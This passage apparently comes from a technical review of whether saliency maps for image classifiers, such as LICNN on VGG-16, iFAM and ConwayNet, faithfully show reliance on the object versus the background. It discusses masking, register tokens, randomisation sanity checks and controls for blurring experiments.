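LICNN puts gates at every ReLU layer, so it can stop some of this mixing before it happens. If it closes the lawn positions after layer 1, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the dog positions end at 2, 3 and 2, as they would without the lawn. Only a lawn value directly beside the dog can still affect the dog positions, because the first convolution comes before the first gate. If the gates matched the object mask in every layer of VGG-16, background information would leak in only from a border one pixel wide. Gating would then be almost as thorough as removing the background from the picture.

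LICNN, however, has no object mask, and its formula can leave nearly all of the first layer open, depending on the scale of the values. If the early layers stay open, information about the lawn spreads into the dog's neurons as usual, and gates in the late layers cannot remove it.

The lawn can also affect which gates open, because Cao and colleagues set the gates using the first, ungated pass. Suppose a late neuron adds 2 from a dog location and 3 from the lawn, then subtracts 4. Its output is 1, so it passes a gradient back to the dog location and helps keep it open. Without the lawn, the sum would be −2, the neuron would output 0, and the dog location would get no gradient from it. The lawn would therefore still affect which locations open even if the second pass blocked every lawn value.

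One way to measure the first kind of leak would be to hold the gates fixed, replace the lawn with a different background and record how much the open neurons change. Recomputing the gates for the new background would also measure the lawn's effect on which neurons are open.

### Masking the picture or its features

Experiments with birds show how much a mask's position in the network can matter. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on 5,994 photographs of 200 species from the CUB collection and tested them on Waterbirds, which shows the same birds in front of scenes from other photographs. An early mask blanks the background in the picture itself. A late mask lets the network process the full picture, then sets the background positions in the last feature map to zero. Both masks come from a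 separate network that outlines the bird, and the classifiers used them in both training and testing.

The table gives the percentage of Waterbirds pictures that each version classified correctly. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which divides the picture into small squares called patches, and here it classifies from their average.

| Classifier | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
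|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, only the output layer trained on birds | 66.0 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, all layers trained on birds | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| ViT-B, all layers trained on birds | 67.7 | 84.5 | 89.2 |

On the original CUB photographs, the three versions in each row differed by at most 2.3 points. The large differences appeared only when the backgrounds no longer matched the birds.

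In the first two rows, late masking achieved 85 per cent of the early mask's gain when the earlier layers were frozen, but only 21 per cent when all layers learned from the bird pictures. With the earlier layers frozen, most of the harmful background information was therefore still at the background positions. A likely reason for the lower figure is that habitat helps to identify species in the training photographs, so the earlier layers learned to carry information about it to the bird's positions, where the mask could not remove it.

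Neither row matches LICNN exactly. All of VGG-16's layers were trained for the task that LICNN explains, as in the second row, but without a mask, so training did not specifically reward moving background information onto the object. The leak in VGG-16 could therefore be smaller than the second row suggests, but finding out would require measuring it in that network.

Some of the late mask's weakness may come from its coarse outline. ConvNeXt's last feature map has one position for every 32 pixels, so positions at the bird's edge also contain background. In the smaller ConvNeXt-S, accuracy was 77.2 per cent with the mask after the last stage, 81.2 per cent with the mask one stage earlier, and 88.0 per cent with the picture itself masked. In the larger ConvNeXt-L, moving the mask one stage earlier made almost no difference (79.4 and 79.7 per cent), while masking the picture gave 88.2 per cent.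 The transformer's patches are only 14 pixels wide in a 518-pixel picture, yet its late mask still scored 4.7 points lower than its early one. The coarse outline is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Object information in background patches

A vision transformer represents each image patch by a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, a step called attention lets each token take in a weighted average of all the others, so a lawn token can receive information about the dog in the very first layer instead of through a gradually widening receptive field. Many transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information for the final answer. When Aniraj and colleagues let the classifier use the class token as well as the patches, accuracy with the late mask fell from 84.5 to 74.8 per cent. The mask covers only patches, so background information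 already in the class token still reached the classifier.

Some background tokens contain remarkably little background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, examined a large version of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. About 2 per cent of its patch tokens had a far higher norm, meaning that their numbers were much larger overall, and these were mostly in uniform areas of background. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read various kinds of information from a single token:

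| Read from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Its own position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 18.6% | 84.9% |
| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |

A single token for a patch of sky is enough to identify the bird in front of it about 85 per cent of the time. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole picture. Gating off such a patch therefore removes information about the bird, and a map that marks the patch as important does not show that the sky itself mattered.

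This does not hold for every transformer. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the ImageNet test and found a larger advantage for high-norm tokens in the big DINOv2 model, 68.3 against 50.0 per cent. The advantage was about 10 points in two smaller models, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. The small DINOv2 model had almost no gap, and in PVT, a transformer that reduces its resolution in stages, high-norm tokens did worse than ordinary ones.

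Being able to read information from a token also does not prove that the network uses it there. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm tokens in an OpenCLIP model to about ten neurons. By editing these neurons' outputs, they could move the tokens to any position in the picture. Setting the neurons to zero reduced ImageNet accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent, but accuracy returned to 71.3 when they added a constant, averaged over 1,000 pictures, to each attention step. This constant contains no information about the picture being classified. Accuracy evidently fell because the network needed something to attend to, not because it lost evidence from the object or the background.

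Work on registers supports the same conclusion. Registers are extra tokens that Darcet and colleagues add so that the network doesn't have to store information in patches. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the accuracy of the largest DINOv2 model stayed at 87.0 per cent when all registers, in every layer, were replaced with their averages over 10,000 images.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, nevertheless argue that registers carry information about the individual picture. The registers look nearly identical across pictures because a few very large values dominate them, but the network scales those values down before computing attention. They restricted the class token's last attention step to either patches or registers. In small models, the patches alone almost reproduced the full result,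 but in the largest model the registers came closer than the patches did. For one picture, the result from the patches was practically unrelated to the full result, although the attention map over the patches looked clean.

These findings are compatible if the registers hold information that the network can also obtain elsewhere. Replacing the registers with averages in every layer allows later layers to obtain that information elsewhere, whereas cutting them off at the last step does not. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) found that removing the strongest features of high-norm patch tokens changed the network's representation by only 0.31 per cent. This result adds little here because they used the small DINOv2 model, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no clear high-norm group.

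### Classifiers that receive only selected regions

A more reliable way to keep the background out is to build a classifier whose final stage never receives it. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design, called iFAM ("inherently faithful attention maps"). A first transformer processes the whole picture and assigns each patch to the background or to one of several object parts. It learns this from class labels and general assumptions about the shape of parts, without human-drawn outlines. The parts together form a binary mask, and a second transformer classifies the picture using only the patches inside it.

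The second transformer enforces the mask in every layer. Attention normally computes a score for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. iFAM adds a number M to each score first:

weights = softmax(scores + M)

The mask M is 0 if both patches are selected and −∞ otherwise. Since e^(−∞) is 0, an excluded patch gets an attention weight of exactly zero. The registers can also attend only to selected patches, so information from excluded patches can't pass through them.

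Unlike LICNN, this guarantees that no change to the excluded patches can alter the answer as long as the mask stays the same. A soft mask would not guarantee this, because it gives excluded patches a small weight instead of zero, so a large enough value could still affect the answer.

The design also makes classifiers less sensitive to unfamiliar backgrounds. On the Waterbirds pictures with 200 species, iFAM reached 86.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.0 for its first stage alone, which masks late features. Some of that gain might come from training a second transformer, but accuracy was still 83.7 per cent when the second transformer was frozen. On ImageNet pictures with exchanged backgrounds, iFAM lost 2.4 percentage points when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class, while an ordinary DINOv2 transformer of the same size lost 6.0.

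The remaining 2.4 points are consistent with the limits of the guarantee. The answer depends on both the selected patches and the mask, and the background may have influenced the mask because the first transformer still processes the whole picture.

Background information leaks most obviously through a mask that includes background. On the Waterbirds pictures, iFAM's masks overlapped the true outlines by only 64 to 70 per cent, measured as shared area divided by combined area. In another test, the classifier had to separate cats from dogs after training on mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs. With eight parts, one part regularly covered pieces of the room, so the second transformer received misleading evidence even though it followed its mask exactly. Leaving this part out raised accuracy on the hardest group, dogs indoors, from 78.8 to 81.7 per cent.

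A similar problem arose in detecting collapsed lungs from chest X-rays. Drainage tubes often reveal the diagnosis because doctors insert them as treatment. One of iFAM's parts covered the middle of the chest, where such tubes are common. Removing that part slightly improved results on the hardest group but worsened the average result.

The shape of the mask can also carry information, even if every selected patch lies on the object, because the second transformer receives each patch's position. If the first transformer identified a species from its habitat, it could in principle encode the species by including or leaving out particular patches of the bird. Eight patches allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns, enough to give each of the 200 species its own. Aniraj and colleagues note that earlier selector designs could encode the class in this way. Their requirement that patches form consistent parts should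 make this harder, and removing it lowered accuracy on Waterbirds to 80.2 per cent. That drop doesn't show that the selector had begun to encode the class, since it may have selected more background instead.

Testing a two-stage transformer on a new background, first with the original mask and then with a new one, would show whether the background affects the class score through patch selection. With the original mask held fixed, a new background outside it cannot change the score. If the first transformer then selects patches again for the new image, any change in the score must come from the selection. VGG-16 does not allow this separation, and a two-stage transformer cannot provide it for VGG-16 because its masks explain only its own predictions.

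## Does the map reflect what the network learned or the suppression rule?

A suppression map depends on both the classifier's learned weights and the rule that switches off neurons or filters the backward signal. Either could explain why the map covers only the dog. To find out which, an experimenter can destroy what the network has learned, apply the same rule again and see whether the map changes.

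### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a widely used test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the cascading form, the experimenter replaces the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the top down, and computes a new map for the same picture after each step until no learned weights remain. In the independent form, the experimenter randomizes a single layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in all the others. With a random top layer, the classifier performs at chance, so a map that stays the same cannot explain the original classification.

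Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, did not.

Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply a gradient by the picture, so the outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several steps of randomizing the weights. But the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost at once, because the random weights scrambled the signs.

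The gradient map of an untrained network can also show outlines without such a multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a network made of one 3-by-3 kernel, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the kernel weights that connect it to active neurons. Where the image is uniform, every pixel has the same pattern of active neurons around it and so the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random.

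A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. For such a network, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, so a plausible map does not show that the classifier learned anything useful about the object.

### LICNN and the junco

Marcinek applied both forms of the randomisation test to his version of LICNN, using VGG-16 and a picture of a junco, a small bird that also appears in the original study. He compared each new map with the original map using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly they rank the pixels. He also correlated their histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map. Similarity fell as he randomised more layers, and he concluded that LICNN passes, with results comparable to those of the gradient and Grad-CAM. He shows this test only on the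 junco picture and gives no average over a larger set.

The first steps of the cascade are informative because his maps were response-based, meaning that they added up neurons' outputs. These steps randomise the three fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the layer below. This does not change the convolutional layers' outputs in the first pass, so any change in the map at this stage must come from the gates, which depend on gradients that have passed through the random layers.

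However, the gates could have changed simply because the gradients shrank. Marcinek takes gradients after softmax, and his rule closes more locations when gradients are small. If a random top layer gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability near 0.001, softmax scales the gradients by about 0.001, compared with 0.09 for a class with a probability of 0.9. Parts of the map could then disappear regardless of the gradients' pattern. LICNN also adds up the maps for the five most probable classes, which will be different in a random network, and Marcinek does not say whether he kept the original five. Rescaling the gradients and keeping the original five classes would remove both uncertainties.

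Even with these controls, passing the test would show only that the map depends on the weights. In the two-by-two example, a map that totals 5 on the dog (its contribution without the lawn) and one that totals 7 (its contribution with the lawn) would both change when the weights do. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly presents the test as a necessary condition. A map can depend on every weight and still mark the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore infers too much when it reports low similarity after randomisation for a new classifier and concludes that the regions its maps highlight "are indeed what the model sees".

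A more useful test for a suppression method would measure how much of the map lies on the object before and after randomisation. LICNN's map of the junco could change in detail after randomisation and still be a compact patch on the bird. The picture, the architecture and the inhibition rule would then explain the patch's position, since a random network has learned nothing about birds.

### Why rules that keep only positive signals ignore the class

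Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why Guided Backpropagation fails. Take a small patch of the picture and a large number of random kernels. A kernel's neuron is active if the kernel matches the patch more than it opposes it. If we average the kernels, counting the inactive ones as zero, their random weights cancel in every direction except that of the patch itself. The result is

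(c / √(2π)) · patch / |patch|

where c is the standard deviation of the weights and |patch| is the patch's length as a vector. The ordinary gradient multiplies each active kernel by a positive or negative number from the layers above, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative numbers. The copies then add up, and the map approximately reproduces the picture for any class.

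A trained network's map reproduces only part of the picture, because learned kernels respond to some patches and not to others. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's learned weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, less of the picture appeared in the map. Once the learned weights reached the first layer of the last convolutional block, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network, even though all the fully connected layers were still random. The map's clean background therefore comes from the convolutional kernels, and the layers that choose the class contribute almost nothing to it.

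They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed nearly the same.

With a threshold of zero, the "recovering" procedure of the 2018 feedback network performs the same computation as Guided Backpropagation, which would explain why its maps for the elephant and the zebra were so alike. In practice, Cao and colleagues used layer means as thresholds, so the maps need not match Guided Backpropagation exactly.

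According to *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), Excitation Backprop fails for a related reason. It divides each neuron's signal into positive shares for the neurons below, and repeated sharing gradually erases where the signal started. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The left neuron passes 70 per cent of its signal to the left neuron below and 30 per cent to the right, while the right neuron passes 40 per cent to the left and 60 per cent to the right. If the signal for "dog" starts at the left neuron and the signal for "stove" at the right, after four layers both are split about 57 per cent to the left and 43 per cent to the right.

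| Layers passed | "Dog" signal on the left neuron | "Stove" signal on the left neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.002 |

After five layers, the two classes produce practically the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove this more generally. If each layer's shares form a matrix without negative entries, then under mild conditions the product of many such matrices approaches rank one, so every starting signal approaches the same pattern and only its overall size can differ. Negative values can prevent this. If the right neuron in the example passed −0.4 instead of 0.4 to the left, the two signals would never approach a common pattern.

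Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by replacing the backward signal at a late layer with two unrelated random signals and comparing the results at earlier layers, using 200 pictures per network. For the rule that Excitation Backprop uses, the median cosine similarity (1 means the same pattern) exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. On VGG-16, the same rule gave virtually identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Signals converge more slowly in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones because each neuron passes its signal only to nearby positions.

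The contrastive form of Excitation Backprop introduces negative values only at the final layer and then uses the positive rule as before. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but point out that more fully connected layers would make them insensitive again. Making the classes compete for pixels can also improve a method's result on the randomisation test. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, another modified backward rule, kept the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised, while a competitive version removed much of it.

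Carrying negative values through every layer may not be enough to prevent convergence. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image, was the only modified backward rule that passed Sixt and colleagues' test. When they stopped its positive and negative signals from influencing each other, each converged separately. Relative Sectional Propagation also passes the two signs down separately. Its equal subtraction in each layer might counteract the convergence, but nobody seems to have checked this.

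LICNN uses ordinary gradients to set its gates, so none of this counts against it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds to randomisation.

### Problems with the test itself

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that noise does extremely well on the test, which is the paper's main objection to it. The usual similarity measure, SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch and depends on how their values vary together. The values in two maps of unrelated noise don't vary together, so the maps' similarity is close to the minimum. A noisy method can therefore score better than a precise one, and plain gradients are known to be noisy.

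The test also assumes that a random top layer should change the map everywhere, which is not always correct. If a network's lower layers do not respond to a lawn, the layers above them cannot either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lawn blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16's first 12 layers and gave the rest five different sets of random weights. Their maps still marked a fish's outline and parts of a face, and still left grass and the surface of a lake mostly blank.

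Strong activity in the remaining layers tends to stay important too. If a group of very active neurons raises the sum in a randomised neuron, an equally large group with a fifth of the activity has only about a 6 per cent chance of raising it more, according to Binder and colleagues' formula. In some architectures, randomisation barely affects the output. ResNet-34 has connections that carry values past a layer unchanged, and its 1,000 class scores still correlated clearly with the originals after the researchers randomised one layer.

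These problems help to explain a conflict between tests. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each, one after another. Blurring the regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, lowered the prediction much more than blurring those chosen by the plain gradient, which passes, perhaps because blurring whatever the convolutional layers respond to strongly will harm almost any prediction. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes both results to the removal of negative signals.

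The numbers also vary with the task and with how researchers handle signs. Integrated gradients, for instance, passes if they compare signed values but fails if they take absolute values first. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the original program that kept Guided Backpropagation's maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their corrected version, the maps still don't depend on the last layer, so the main finding holds.

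Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank methods that pass. On that advice, Marcinek's results support the finding that LICNN's map responds to the weights, but not the suggestion that it does so as well as Grad-CAM.

### Inhibition that is present during training

ConwayNet offers a better-controlled comparison, because Cohen and Gilmore trained networks with and without built-in inhibition and tested both the maps and what the networks relied on. Their main map experiments used MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits on a black background. One pair of networks had two convolutional stages, and the other was fully connected with ten hidden layers.

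They computed the gradient of the correct class's score and summarised each map as

log₁₀ (average gradient size per pixel on the digit / average gradient size per pixel elsewhere)

A value of 0 means that digit and background pixels have equal gradients on average, and +1 means that those on the digit are ten times as large. The mask for the digit includes a margin of one pixel. To measure reliance, Cohen and Gilmore replaced object pixels with random noise, did the same to an equal number of background pixels, and recorded the accuracy each time. The results are averages over five networks and 1,000 test pictures:

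| | Convolutional, inhibition | Convolutional, plain | Fully connected, inhibition | Fully connected, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original pictures | 98.8% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy, noise on the object | 60.5% | 74.4% | 85.3% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, noise on the background | 96.3% | 67.0% | 79.8% | 96.9% |
| Log-ratio of the map | +1.13 | +0.47 | +0.71 | +0.30 |
| Log-ratio before training | +0.89 | +1.09 | +0.36 | 0.00 |

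All four trained networks had maps that favoured the digit in practically every picture. But two of the networks, the plain convolutional network and the fully connected network with inhibition, lost more accuracy from noise on the background than from noise on the digit. For these two, a map that favoured the digit did not mean that the background mattered less.

In the convolutional network with inhibition, the map agrees with the noise test. Gradients were about 13 times as large on the digit as elsewhere, and accuracy fell by 38 points with noise on the digit but by only 2.5 with noise on the background. When the noise was at least three pixels from the digit, accuracy hardly changed (98.2 per cent), while the plain network's accuracy fell to 86.2 per cent.

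If adding noise to a black background lowers accuracy, the output depends on what the background contains. The drop does not mean that the background had been supplying evidence for the correct digit, because noise adds bright specks that could look like strokes.

The gradient can reach the picture through the learned weights or through the inhibition rule, which uses the brightness of neighbouring positions and has no learned parameters. Cohen and Gilmore blocked the second route by treating the inhibition values as constants in the backward pass. In the convolutional network, the log-ratio rose from +1.13 to +1.28, so the map does not depend on that route.

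In the fully connected network, the same change shrank the gradient from about 4 × 10⁻² per pixel to 4 × 10⁻¹³. About 80 per cent of the network's positions have inhibition values close to zero, and these values multiply the signal passing through the weights in each of the ten layers. Almost all of the map therefore depended on the inhibition route, which is most sensitive where neighbouring pixels have intermediate brightness. On a black background, this happens only near the strokes, so the rule would mark the digit whether or not the network relied on it.

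Blocking the route doesn't fully separate learning from the rule in the convolutional network either, because the inhibition values still multiply the gradient that passes through the weights. On MNIST pictures, the rule makes this factor 8.5 times as large on the strokes as off them, which alone would give a log-ratio of about +0.93. Cohen and Gilmore are right to treat the noise test as their main evidence, because it involves no gradient.

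Results from the untrained networks support the same conclusion. Before training, the convolutional network with inhibition had gradients about 8 times as large on the digit as outside it. The plain network's were about 12 times as large, and training reduced this ratio to 3. An untrained network can therefore match a trained one on this measure, so the score is meaningful only when compared with the same network's score before training.

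The gradient in the convolutional network is also an approximation, because it leaves out each pixel's effect on the brightness statistics used to normalise the picture. The exact gradient gave +0.95 instead of +1.13 and ranked the pixels almost identically.

The effect seems specific to this rule. When Cohen and Gilmore replaced it with an existing filter based on surround modulation, in which a neuron's surroundings alter its response, the log-ratio was only +0.04. Mixing a blurred copy of each layer's input into its output gave log-ratios of +0.37 to +0.48, about the same as no inhibition. Having neighbours damp one another, as in biology, is therefore not enough to produce an object-centred map.

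The maps from the two networks with inhibition both favour the digit more strongly than those from the corresponding plain networks. The convolutional network's maps reflected its reliance on the digit, which the noise test confirmed, but the fully connected network's maps reflected the inhibition rule. Neither the maps nor their log-ratios would have revealed this difference.

The result may not extend from handwritten digits to photographs, because a brightness threshold alone separates a digit from its background. Cohen and Gilmore trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but could not score its maps because the set has no object masks. On handwritten characters, the larger network showed only a weak effect. Placing a learned convolution before the first inhibition layer removed the localisation in the small network too, and LICNN's first gates also come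 after a learned convolution.

A more basic difference from LICNN is that ConwayNet's weights developed under inhibition, and Cohen and Gilmore ran their noise test on the same network that produced the maps. In LICNN, VGG-16 learned and classifies without gates, but the maps come from a gated version. A comparable experiment would add noise to the background and measure the accuracy of both versions, with the gates fixed at their values for the original picture. If the noise lowered the accuracy of VGG-16 but not of the gated version, the gates would have reduced the network's reliance on the background, and the map would describe this less sensitive network rather than the one that made the prediction.

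## What do blurring and masking experiments show, and which controls do they need?

Changing part of a picture and running the classifier again is the most direct way to find out what it relies on. Marcinek did this with VGG-16 by blurring everything either outside or inside LICNN's maps. He then checked whether the correct class was still among the five most probable (top-5 accuracy). He used 7,500 ordinary ImageNet pictures and 7,500 from ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, known as natural adversarial examples. His Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, had a radius of 2, 5 or 10 pixels.

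On the ordinary pictures, accuracy fell as Marcinek blurred the background more strongly. Blurring the object also lowered accuracy, but about half of it remained even at the strongest blur. On the adversarial pictures, blurring the background did not lower top-5 accuracy, which rose slightly at radius 10. Marcinek concludes that the background visibly influences the network's predictions.

VGG-16 classified an image of a golden retriever in front of a taxi as a taxi. LICNN's map mainly marked the dog's head, so blurring the background blurred most of the taxi. The network then ranked "golden retriever" first, although "school bus" stayed second. The original answer therefore depended on pixels outside the area that the map marked most strongly, and the map alone would not have shown this.

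The averages are harder to interpret because Marcinek had to assume that the maps cover the objects precisely. Suppose a map covers only a dog's head, and the classifier ignores the background completely. Blurring "the background" would also blur the dog's body, which could lower accuracy. Blurring "the object" would leave the body sharp, which could explain why half of the accuracy remains.

### Object masks from another source

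Object masks that people drew without seeing the maps would fix this, and they exist for many ImageNet pictures. They would also show how much of the area Marcinek blurred as background was part of an object. He does not state the map value above which a pixel counted as object, so the boundary depends on an unstated threshold as well as on the map.

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) cropped pictures from the same adversarial collection using independent boxes. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each picture, which gave 7,373 usable crops. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0 per cent on the full pictures to 25.17 per cent on the crops, while that of EfficientNet-B7, a much stronger classifier, rose from 38.09 to 49.29 per cent.

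Cropping also enlarges the object, which is also a problem with the feedback network's second look. Li and colleagues therefore sorted the crops by size and showed each one to ResNet-50 at roughly the object's original size. Accuracy was then 16.94 per cent, so they attribute about two thirds of the gain mainly to removing the background and the rest to enlargement. The control is approximate because they rounded the longer side of each object up to 14, 28, 56, 112 or 224 pixels, so an object 113 pixels wide would still have nearly doubled in size.

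The starting value of 0 per cent is also misleading. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one particular ResNet-50 misclassified, so any change to the pictures could only raise that network's accuracy. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021), the same ResNet-50 reached 2.8 per cent on versions with only the foreground left, but a ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached about 2.2 per cent on the unaltered pictures. Retraining the network therefore helped almost as much as removing the background.

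The gain from cropping is much larger than either figure, so this selection effect probably explains little of it. It is less clear why crops help so much more than isolated foregrounds. Possible reasons are that some enlargement remained even in the size-controlled test and that a crop looks more like an ordinary photograph than a cut-out object does.

The selection also weakens Marcinek's comparison between the two collections. The pictures in ImageNet-A were not selected using VGG-16, but different networks share many of their errors, so VGG-16's accuracy on them was presumably low from the start. A low accuracy has little room to fall, so the absence of a drop is weak evidence that these backgrounds had been misleading the network.

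### Equal areas and changes in both directions

If an attribution map marks a fifth of a picture as the object, blurring the background changes four times as many pixels as blurring the object. Accuracy under the two blurs therefore differs partly because the blurred areas differ in size. A fair comparison blurs an area of background as large as the object. Moving the object mask to random places in the picture keeps its area and shape, and shows how much any blur of that size lowers accuracy. The object's own effect is the drop in accuracy when the mask is on the object minus the average drop when it is moved.

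For a fixed area, such as 10 per cent of the picture, Fong and colleagues search for the smooth mask that gives the highest class score when everything outside it is blurred. One could keep the 10 per cent that LICNN ranks highest and compare its score with the best possible score for that area and with the score of a random mask.

They also found that VGG-16's score for a picture of a porcupine was higher with about 15 per cent of the picture preserved than with all of it. A high score from a small region therefore doesn't show that the rest of the picture has no effect on the output, because the rest may lower the score.

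Marcinek's examples need a different control. He looked through the adversarial pictures that VGG-16 classified correctly only after he blurred the background, where "correctly" means that the right class was among the top five. In dozens of these pictures the background contained another recognisable object, as with the taxi, and in dozens more it only suggested one. After blurring, "ant" still came second to "barn spider" for a picture of an ant, and the correct class came fifth for a bullfrog.

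Almost any disturbance will correct some of 7,500 answers and spoil others. Suppose that blurring the background corrects 150 answers and spoils 140. Someone who examines only the 150 will find plenty of convincing cases, yet the net gain is 10 pictures, or 0.13 percentage points. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

(150 − 140)² / (150 + 140) = 0.34

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Marcinek reports a small rise in top-1 accuracy on the adversarial pictures but says it is too small to confirm a trend. Counting the answers that blurring corrects and spoils, with both the original and moved masks, would show whether blurring the actual background has a different effect from blurring with a moved mask.

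### Pictures unlike any in training

A blurred lawn is still green. For a pattern that repeats every p pixels, a Gaussian blur of radius r leaves this fraction of the contrast:

e^(−2π²r²/p²)

After a blur of radius 10, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps less than 1 per cent of its contrast, but one that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 82 per cent. The blur removes blades of grass and strands of fur but leaves large patches of colour and the rough shape of a large object. This remaining information may account for some of the accuracy that survived when Marcinek blurred the objects.

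Stronger replacements create another problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random 16-pixel-wide squares in ImageNet pictures. With half of each picture blacked out, ResNet-50 often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". The network was responding to the pattern of black squares, an effect the researchers call missingness bias. This bias also changed predictions when they removed the least important squares first.

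The bias can make a good explanation look no better than a random one. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that hides regions of an image in many combinations and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. Blacking out the regions that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 changed its predictions about as often as blacking out random regions. With a vision transformer, they deleted the tokens of the hidden patches instead of blacking them out, and removing LIME's top regions then changed predictions clearly more often than removing random ones.

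A convolutional network needs a complete grid, so nobody can simply delete part of its input. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, come close with a procedure called layer masking. It runs an already trained network on an irregularly shaped piece of a picture. At each convolutional or pooling layer it does the following:

1. Set everything outside the mask to zero.
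2. Fill a strip just outside the mask with the average of the neighbouring values inside it, and repeat until the strip is as wide as the layer's kernel.
3. Apply the layer.
4. Keep every output for which the kernel covered at least one position inside the mask. These positions form the mask for the next layer.

The strip prevents false edges. Suppose positions on a dog hold 8, the lawn to its right holds 7, and a kernel subtracts the value on its right from the value on its left. At the border, the kernel gives 8 − 7 = 1. Setting the lawn to zero changes this to 8 − 0 = 8, as though there were a strong edge. With the strip, the position just right of the border also holds 8, so the kernel gives 8 − 8 = 0. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw these false edges in ResNet-50 when they used zeros without the strip.

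LICNN also sets closed locations to zero in every layer and adds no strip. Its second pass could therefore produce strong responses along the border between open and closed locations. A response-based map would add these to the object's outline, so a crisp outline might come partly from the gates. Comparing LICNN's maps with and without the strip would test this.

Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16-pixel squares from ImageNet pictures either at random or starting with the most important, according to existing importance maps. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy averaged over the whole removal, from 0 to 1:

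| Replacement | Random squares first | Most important squares first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

When parts of a picture were replaced with black or grey squares, removing random parts harmed classification more than removing the most important parts. Scattered squares look like a maze, whereas the important squares tend to lie together. With layer masking, removing the important parts does more harm, as expected. An experiment with a single fill colour can therefore reverse the ranking of two sets of regions.

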